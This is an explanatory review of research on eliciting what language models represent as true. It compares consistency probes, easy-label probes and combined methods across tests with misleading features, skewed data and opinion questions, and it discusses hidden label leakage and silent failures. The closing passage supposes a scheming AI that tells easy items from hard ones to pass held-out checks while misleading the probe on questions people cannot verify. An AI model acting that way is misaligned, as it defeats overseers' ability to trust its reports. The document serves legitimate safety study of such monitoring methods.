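| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | yes | no |
| CCS | yes | no |
| First principal component | yes | no |
| Ensemble with consensus weights | yes | no |
| Probe trained on number comparisons | no | yes |
| CCS loss plus easy-label loss | yes | yes |
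| Principal components weighted by easy labels | yes | yes |
| Random directions weighted by easy labels | no | yes |

The zero-shot prompt, random labels and random probe are baselines. The upper references are a few-shot prompt with golden labels and a probe trained on golden labels for the hard set.

Canavan and colleagues published the scores of individual methods only as charts. The text gives ranges and a few exact values, but no exact value for either way of combining the two sources. Some comparisons between a combined method and its components therefore rely on statements about all the methods together.

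### Professors, punctuation and tense

For the tests with planted features, the 8-billion-parameter model read a GSM8K problem with two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and judged the claim that the first was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues made three modified versions of this dataset. In the first, the prompt attributes one solution's answer to a professor. In the second, one solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods. In the third, one solution is in the past or future tense. They chose at random which solution got the feature, so the feature provides no information about correctness.

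The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on the unmodified problems when the punctuation was changed, and within 2 points when the tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense does.

A 10-point loss in accuracy can mean that a method often follows the professor, who is right half the time. If a method that was right on 75% of the problems follows the professor on 40% of them and judges the rest as before, its accuracy falls to 65%.

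The professor feature hurt every method, including the two combined ones. The paper shows only in a chart how much each combined method lost compared with CCS, the principal-component probe or the easy-label probe. The other two features caused little loss, so the combined methods had little room to help. Overall, the paper concludes that the new methods did better than others in some cases but not reliably.

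The test shows that a probe trained only on number comparisons can track the opinion of a professor who never appeared in its training data. The direction it learns may overlap with agreement. The hard items in this test concern whether one response is "more correct" than another, which resembles "x is larger than y". If this similarity helped the easy labels transfer, results on less similar tasks could be worse.

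### Political statements and uncivil comments

Two other datasets contain naturally occurring competing features. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues labeled each statement for factual correctness and political leaning, with no correlation between the two labels. They asked the model either whether the statement was factually correct or whether it was left-wing, so only the wording of the question indicated which label they wanted.

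When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions agreed more with the political labels, as they should. When it asked about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except the ensembles of principal components still agreed more with the political labels.

On this dataset, weighting the principal components by easy labels did better than either of its ingredients, at least in the sense that its predictions favored the right feature. The easy labels probably aren't the reason, because ensembles of principal components in general favored that feature, including one that uses consensus weights, which need no easy labels. More likely, political leaning dominates the first component, and adding up 128 or 256 components dilutes it. The probe trained on both losses followed political leaning, as did CCS and the easy-label probe.

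Surprisingly, the easy-label probe followed politics, even though number comparisons have nothing to do with politics. One explanation is that the model's representations of truth and political leaning overlap, so left-wing statements look truer to a probe that has learned only to tell true from false. This fits another test, in which Canavan and colleagues applied bootstrapped prompting to a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, and the method ended up classifying all the liberal opinions as correct.

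The LIAR result may also have a simpler cause. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether a politician's claim about a budget is accurate, and no method can elicit knowledge that a model lacks. If so, the supervised probe would also do poorly, but its score appears only in a chart. The text also doesn't give the size of the difference when it describes agreeing "more" with politics, so the difference could be small.

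The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites with labels for several kinds of incivility. The prompt claimed either that the comment was toxic or that it was sexually explicit. The methods detected toxicity well. When asked about sexual content, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that agreed with toxicity about as much as with sexual explicitness, or more. The methods that failed included the ensembles of principal components, which had succeeded on LIAR, and both ways of combining easy labels with the hard set, along with their component methods.

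Bootstrapped prompting was the exception here, but not on LIAR. It is the only unsupervised method in the comparison that relies on the model's answers to the prompt, which may make it more sensitive to the question being asked. Nobody has combined it with easy labels on these datasets.

### Skewed training sets

In many applications, one of the two answers is rare. For instance, a collection of programs written by an AI system may contain very few harmful ones. Easy labels should be especially helpful here, because people can make the easy set as balanced as they like.

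The effect of imbalance on a probe follows from the mean subtraction. Suppose the difference between the two halves reads +1 along the truth direction for every true item and −1 for every false one. If a share q of the items is true, the average is 2q − 1, and the variance that remains after subtracting it is

1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q).

The variance of the truth feature is 1 for a balanced set, about 0.04 for a set that is 99% true, and zero for a set that is entirely true. At 99%, the feature's spread is a fifth of what it is in a balanced set, so the principal-component probe would pick out any unrelated feature with a larger spread than that. For CCS, the true items' values on the truth feature shrink from 1 to 0.02, so the probe would need weights 50 times as large to classify them with the same confidence.

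Using the 8-billion-parameter model, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. They always tested how well the scores ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. As expected, CCS and the principal-component probe did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on a balanced set. When trained only on incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

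The formula above predicts the same failure at both ends, so one of its assumptions must be wrong, most likely the assumption that all items of one kind have the same reading. Suppose a model finds some wrong solutions obviously wrong and others plausible, so that their readings are −4, −2, 0 and 2. Subtracting the average of −1 gives −3, −1, 1 and 3, which still vary widely along the truth direction. If correct solutions all look about equally right to the model, with readings of 3, 3, 4 and 4, subtracting their average leaves only −0.5 and 0.5. This would explain the asymmetry, but Canavan and colleagues did not test it and call the result surprising.

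The easy-label probe doesn't use the training set, so its score is the same at every level of imbalance. Its comparison with the combined methods on GSM8K appears only in a chart. CCS alone still performed well when most solutions were incorrect, so easy labels had less room to improve it there than when most were correct.

#### Safe and malicious commands

The second dataset is more realistic and gives the clearest result about combined methods. It contains 3,438 sequences of computer commands, about two-thirds safe and the rest malicious. The sequences come from 157 tasks, none of which appears in both the training and test sets. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, with both sizes of Llama, and measured how well the scores ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

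When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the easy-label probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 after training only on number comparisons. The same method scored 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set.

With skewed data, both combined methods therefore scored at least 0.12 below the easy-label probe on the larger model. Adding unlabeled examples of the task made the result worse in the setting where a balanced set of trusted labels should have helped most. On the smaller model, the combined methods also scored 0.75 or lower with skewed data. Easy labels alone scored 0.67, and only the chart shows whether the combined methods beat that.

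In their forum post, Canavan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to salient features such as length, which hurt the unsupervised methods even with balanced data. The safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths overall, so length is a poor predictor of safety, but it may still be the most prominent difference between sequences. A moderate contribution from such a feature would be enough to cause the observed loss. If scores are normally distributed within each class, adding an unrelated score with 1.3 times the spread of the easy-label score would lower an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.75.

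In this dataset, a weaker model also wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method that trains on the sequences could therefore raise its score by learning to detect the weaker model's writing instead of malice. Training on number comparisons doesn't reward this, so the 0.87 is probably less affected than scores from methods that use the hard set.

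Canavan and colleagues suggest handling skewed data by getting rough labels from a weak classifier, such as a zero-shot prompt, and using them to pick a more balanced training set. They warn that the rough labels could be wrong for the same reasons as the other labels, for example because of misleading features. On the larger model, the easy-label probe would be a natural choice for the weak classifier. The easy labels would then determine what the unsupervised method trains on, which would make this a combined method, but Canavan and colleagues did not try it.

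A researcher working on a real task would not know that the easy-label probe was the best choice without correct labels for the commands. Canavan and colleagues call this the danger of silent failure. On the smaller model the same choice would have been poor, since 0.67 is well below what CCS achieved with balanced data.

### Questions without a right answer

Some questions have no answer that a model could know, either because they are too hard or because they are matters of opinion. A useful method would give such items intermediate scores, so that people can see which verdicts to rely on. Canavan and colleagues tested this with the 70-billion-parameter model by mixing solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a basic part of personal liberty. Correct solutions should get very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores,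 and opinions something in between.

They measured the result with two numbers. The first is the AUROC on the math solutions. The second, *relative confidence*, compares how widely the scores vary on the two kinds of item. Write G for the scores on math and P for the scores on politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P. If half of all items come from each source, the variance of the scores as a whole is

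Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²,

and relative confidence is the share of this variance that comes from within the math scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X).

It is near 1 if the political scores all lie close to the average math score. The following examples show how it behaves:

| Scores on math | Scores on politics | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | Average 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 96% |
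| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | Average 0, standard deviation 0.82 | 60% |
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | Average 0, standard deviation 1 | 50% |
| Average 3, standard deviation 1 | Average −3, standard deviation 1 | 5% |

The unsupervised, easy-label and combined methods all had a relative confidence below 60%, although some reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the math solutions. According to the second row of the table, a method with the same average score on math and political items would fall below 60% only if its political scores were at least four-fifths as spread out as its math scores.

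The measure doesn't distinguish two failures. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the math solutions well but confidently labeled opinions as if they were facts. CCS gave all the math solutions one kind of score and all the opinions another, as in the last row of the table. The feature "this item is a math problem" can combine with the proposed answer in the same way as "Banana" did with "positive", and the resulting probe is perfectly consistent. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the large difference between the two sources caused some of the failures. Normalizing by cluster might help with the second failure, since math problems and political opinions should form obvious clusters, but they did not run it on this dataset.

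A third failure in the paper is a weak AUROC on the math solutions themselves, as with the easy-weighted ensemble of principal components. Neither this ensemble, nor the probe trained on both losses, nor any of their ingredients exceeded 60% relative confidence. Only a chart shows which came closest.

Easy labels could hardly have solved this problem. They come from number comparisons, which all have a definite answer, so they give a probe examples of true and false but none of "neither". The CCS loss makes the problem worse. A probe should answer 0.5 to a question about gun rights, but the loss's confidence term penalizes that answer, so the combined objective rewards confidence about opinions.

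The upper references did receive examples of "neither". Canavan and colleagues trained the supervised probe to output 0.5 for opinions and labeled opinions "indeterminate" in the golden few-shot prompts. They use the supervised probe's scores as their example of good performance. The easy set could include such examples too, since people can easily write questions of taste, such as which of two colors is prettier, and give them a target of 0.5. The CCS loss on the hard set would still push towards confident answers, so the confidence term would probably need changing too. Neither change appears to have been tested.

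### Why easy labels did not help more

The easy labels help only as far as they transfer to the hard task, and with the 8-billion-parameter model they transferred poorly on the command sequences. All the tests with misleading features used this smaller model. On the command sequences, a larger model changed the ranking of the methods, and Marks and Tegmark's truth directions also lined up better in their largest model. The tests with a professor, political statements and uncivil comments might therefore turn out differently on the larger Llama or on the much larger models released since.

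A stronger model would not solve the problem of features missing from the easy items. The easy labels could penalize a probe for following the professor's opinion if he also appeared in the number comparisons and was wrong half the time. This would raise the cross-entropy on the easy labels from 0.105 to about 1.43 for the earlier example of a probe that reads correctness but gives more weight to the professor's opinion, because that probe is confidently wrong whenever he is.

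This remedy requires the researcher to guess the misleading feature, which the rules of the test forbid. It is also harder to apply to politics than to professors. Easy political statements would have to be checkable facts, such as who won a particular election, that please each side equally often. Adding other true-or-false datasets to the comparisons made little difference in Canavan and colleagues' preliminary tests, possibly because those datasets did not include the misleading feature.

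The poor result on commands also suggests that the hard set had too much influence. If the labels have enough weight, a probe trained on both losses can ignore the hard set and would then match the easy-label probe's 0.87. It fell short by at least 0.12, so either the weight was too small for this task or the CCS loss steered training towards a feature the comparisons could not rule out. The easy-weighted ensembles have a similar limitation, since their temperature can leave most of the weight with mediocre candidates. Canavan and colleagues report no comparison of settings for either method, so the results don't show what better settings could achieve.

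The choice of layer may also have disadvantaged the easy labels. All the probes used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified math problems. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable at different depths for simple facts and for arithmetic, so a probe trained on comparisons and applied to commands could work best at a different layer.

The comparison includes no fine-tuning, and it uses bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because bootstrapped prompting takes much less compute. All the combined methods are probes, so it does not test searches that hold easy labels fixed or filters trained on easy labels. Since February 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication, and no one appears to have published a follow-up that runs such methods on these datasets.

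## Labels hidden in unsupervised evaluations, and whether to train or test on easy labels

Many of the results described above as unsupervised depend on some correct answers. Researchers used them to choose a probe's sign or the layer it reads, to balance the data, or to write consistency rules. Easy labels are meant to supply this kind of outside information, so a combined method looks less useful than it is when compared with a baseline that already has it.

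### The sign of a probe

Burns and colleagues used test accuracy to choose a probe's sign, and Canavan and colleagues used AUROC to choose the sign of every probe trained without labels. The choice takes one bit of information for each test set, but it can raise measured accuracy a lot. CCS averaged 71.2% in the original experiments. If a coin flip decided the sign, a probe of that quality would be right on either 71.2% or 28.8% of the items, which averages 50%, so choosing the better sign adds about 21 points.

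Easy labels could supply most of it. If the probe were equally accurate on the easy items, a single trusted label would raise expected accuracy from 50% to 59%, and a majority vote of 15 would raise it to 69.5%.

The rule can also raise the score of a probe that has found the wrong feature. Suppose a probe tracks how pleasant an outcome is, which matches the correct answer on 40% of the test items. Reversing its sign gives a reported accuracy of 60%. A combined method that tracked the same feature, with its sign fixed by easy labels, could score 40%. A later review of the CCS paper on the forum LessWrong noted that CCS therefore can't do worse than chance, while competing methods can. The reviewer thought a fairer comparison would lower the headline numbers considerably but not change the main findings, and hoped someone would check.

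In Canavan and colleagues' comparison, the rule favors the purely unsupervised probes over the easy-label and combined probes, which get their sign from the easy labels. The rule therefore doesn't explain the easy-label probe's lead on the command sequences.

### The layer and the balance of the data

All of Canavan and colleagues' probes read the layer where CCS scored best on the unmodified math problems, and finding that layer requires labels. The smaller Llama has 32 layers and the larger one has 80, so the choice uses at most 5 or 6.3 bits of information from the labels, respectively. On the math tests, this information comes from the answers to the task that is supposed to be unlabeled, and it favors CCS over the other probes. The choice is easier to defend on the command sequences, because the math labels come from a different task that people can check. The researchers were in effect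 using easy labels to pick a layer.

Burns and colleagues chose layers without labels. They used the last layer, and for models with a separate encoder and decoder they took the half that generally gave the lower CCS loss. This rule can fail badly. For UnifiedQA it selects the encoder, whose probe did little better than guessing on the dataset that Fry and colleagues examined, while the decoder probe was almost always right. A few labels from that dataset would have shown this difference.

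Balancing a dataset also requires access to its answers. Knowing that exactly 500 of 1,000 items are true leaves only about one in 40 of the possible labelings, which provides another 5 bits of information. Both CCS and bootstrapped prompting rely on this balance. On the gender task, each pair contains one post by a man and one by a woman, so the rule that exactly one of the two claims is true depends on the golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only under idealized conditions, which include balanced training sets.

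### TruthfulQA's consistency groups

TruthfulQA gives several candidate answers to each question, and ICM requires information about which of them contradict one another. Wen and colleagues took this from the answer key, requiring two answers to the same question to get the same label if their golden labels match and opposite labels if they differ. Shrivastava and colleagues adopted the rule for comparison and explained how it leaks label information.

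Their example is the question of which European city is the largest that doesn't host its national government. Four of the candidate answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, have the same golden label. A consistency rule that didn't use the answer key would allow at most one of them to be true, which leaves five possible labelings. The rule taken from the answer key, that all four share a label, leaves only two, all true or all false. Since the answers contradict one another, a prompt that marks all four "True" may get a lower mutual predictability, which would push the search towards "all false". The search could then get four labels right without using any information about the cities' sizes.

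The groups also let the model combine its guesses. Suppose it judges each answer correctly 70% of the time, its errors are independent, and a question has five true and five false answers. Judging each answer separately, it gets 70% of them right on average. If the rule links all ten labels so that the majority of its guesses determines them all, it gets the whole question right about 90% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

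Two results limit how much of ICM's score the leak can explain. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions, changed only to make them consistent, came close to golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K but not on TruthfulQA, so the groups alone don't produce the high score. And when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately. But ICM is only about one point below golden labels on TruthfulQA, so a moderate inflation is enough to hide any room for improvement. The groups also exaggerate the gap between ICM and CCS, because CCS did not benefit from them.

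| Use of labels | Information supplied | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Sign chosen on the test set | 1 bit per test set | CCS, principal-component and random probes |
| Layer chosen on labeled math problems | at most 5 or 6.3 bits | CCS |
| Balanced set of 1,000 items | about 5 bits | Methods that subtract averages or assume an even split |
| TruthfulQA groups | all but one bit per question | ICM and consistent bootstrapping |

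A fair comparison would give every method the same easy labels and no others. A CCS probe that uses number comparisons to set its sign is already a combined method, and the simplest one. Comparing it with a probe trained on both the CCS loss and a supervised loss on the labels would show what training on the labels adds beyond the sign. Canavan and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a probe that uses the labels only for its sign.

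### The argument for doing without labels

In a 2022 post, Burns argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones. If people rate a system that knows more than they do, it may learn to make only claims that they can assess, leaving much of its knowledge unused, or to make false claims that they can't catch. An unsupervised method doesn't use human judgments, so it runs the same way on questions that are too hard for people. Its success on questions that people can check is therefore some evidence of how it does on questions that they can't.

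Burns qualified this himself. He suspected that current models represent only something like "what a human would say is true", and that later models may also represent what they themselves take to be true. A method that finds what a human would say in current models might keep finding it in a model that represents both.

He proposed to distinguish the model's own belief from the human-belief feature without labels. After listing the features that satisfy the consistency conditions, he expected one to three bits of uncertainty to remain about which was the model's belief, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. To settle the last bit, he suggested using questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these, the human-belief feature should give about 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident. The CCS loss already favors the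 confident feature, because its confidence term penalizes answers near 0.5. Hard unlabeled questions can therefore separate the two features, which easy labels can't do because the features agree on easy questions. The method fails where people are confidently wrong, since the human-belief feature is confident there too.

### Whether labels are for testing

In a comment under the post, a researcher with a separate approach to eliciting latent knowledge questioned the contrast between unsupervised and supervised methods. The researcher argued that unsupervised methods work well if the model represents truth in a simple way, but that supervised methods with a complexity penalty need much the same assumption. On this view, the simplicity of the representation matters much more than whether the method uses labels.

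The commenter added that a method is strictly more likely to work if it also uses whatever labels are available, but that anyone who needs the labels to get good performance should probably assume the method is overfitting to the labeled items and will fail elsewhere. On this view, unsupervised methods would be useful mostly for validation. The commenter was not sure whether to train on consistency and test on labels, or the other way around. Burns basically agreed about validation, but doubted that consistency could serve as the test. He didn't think people would learn much more from finding that a supervised probe was consistent in ways they could check. He was optimistic that enough unsupervised properties could single out the truth, and did not expect human oversight to help much with that. In another reply, he said supervision "seems useful too for some parts of the problem", such as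 training a model to write text that people find useful while a method like CCS checks that it is correct.

The claim that labels can only help holds for an ideal learner that gives each source the right weight. Real methods give the labels a fixed weight, which may be too large. On the command sequences, the smaller Llama's easy-label probe did worse than CCS with balanced data, so a combined probe that gave the labels a large weight would probably have done worse than CCS alone.

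The risk of overfitting depends on how many options the labels are used to choose between. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit 15 labels perfectly in many ways, so its success on those 15 items isn't evidence that it will work on others. But 15 labels are enough to rule out the unrelated candidates among a few hundred ready-made ones, so a method can need labels for that choice without overfitting.

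### The argument for training on them

The experiments with misleading features are the best argument for training on the easy labels, because unsupervised methods often learned the misleading feature instead of the truth. Keeping all the easy labels for testing might have revealed these failures, but would have left nothing to replace the failed probe.

In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reported a poll of five of the researchers. They were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. These figures are opinions about methods without labels. But if the trouble is that consistency picks out the most prominent feature, a test that rejects that feature still doesn't find the right one.

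When a probe fails a test on easy labels, researchers naturally try another, and repeating this amounts to training on those labels. A probe unrelated to the labels has less than a 1% chance of matching all seven easy labels in a set, but if a researcher tests 256 such probes on the same seven, about two will match by chance. A researcher who uses labels to choose a probe therefore needs a separate set to test it.

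### Training on some and holding out others

People can produce easy labels with little effort, so a researcher can collect two sets. Suppose the researcher trains a combined method on one set and tests it once on 50 held-out items from the other, with a pass mark of 38 correct. A probe that tracks a feature unrelated to truth on those items would pass about once in 6,500 attempts, while a probe that is right 90% of the time would pass more than 99% of the time.

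It is better to hold out whole kinds of easy task, such as translations or the locations of cities, than a random share of one kind. If the training and test labels both come from number comparisons, passing the test shows only that the probe has learned number comparisons. For instance, Marks and Tegmark's probe that got "smaller than" sentences backwards would have passed a test on held-out "larger than" sentences.

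Even with a good split, testing on easy labels misses the same errors that training on them misses. A probe that tracks correctness but gives more weight to a professor's opinion passes unless a professor appears in the held-out items. A probe that tracks human belief scores 50 out of 50 and might outscore a probe that tracks the truth.

Adding common misconceptions helps only if the researcher scores them separately. If 10 of the 50 items are misconceptions and the rest are plain facts, a probe that follows popular belief gets 40 right and passes, even though it gets every misconception wrong. But if someone can label a misconception, someone has already corrected it, usually in print, so a probe that tracks the beliefs of well-informed writers passes this part too.

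Another commenter on Burns's post suggested a way to use trusted examples without choosing between belief and truth. Given a set of obviously good inputs and a new input x, the method searches for the most consistent probe that gives x a different verdict from the good inputs, and flags x if that probe is highly consistent. An input passes only if every consistent and salient view in the model, including the human one and the model's own, groups it with the good examples. The method would raise false alarms when people would object to an input that the model correctly judges to be good. The search also needs a limit on which probes count as salient, because a probe that gives any chosen verdict on x can be perfectly consistent. No experiment appears to have tested this.

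### Failures that nobody sees

Canavan and colleagues warn that a method's failure on a real task may go unnoticed, because such methods are most useful on tasks without known answers, where nobody can score them. For example, a probe meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice might track the wrong feature. Its verdicts would still be confident and consistent, and nobody would learn of the failure until it had catastrophic results. In a talk on their paper, Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that as AI systems get stronger, it is easier to measure how well they do a task than to learn why they act as they do. Without labels for those reasons, any check on them has to be unsupervised too.

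Two methods can be checked against each other on the hard set without labels. If a CCS probe and an easy-label probe agree on 55% of the items, at least one of them is wrong on each of the other 45%, so at least one has an error rate of 22.5% or more. The comparison doesn't show which method is at fault, and agreement doesn't prove that the probes are accurate, since both may follow human belief.

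Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in the real application, but they add that this doesn't remove the danger, because real tasks may have difficulties that no one foresaw. They also name a difficulty that their own tests don't cover, a scheming AI that deliberately interferes with the elicitation. If it could tell easy items from hard ones, it could let a probe pass every held-out test and still mislead the probe on the questions that people can't check.
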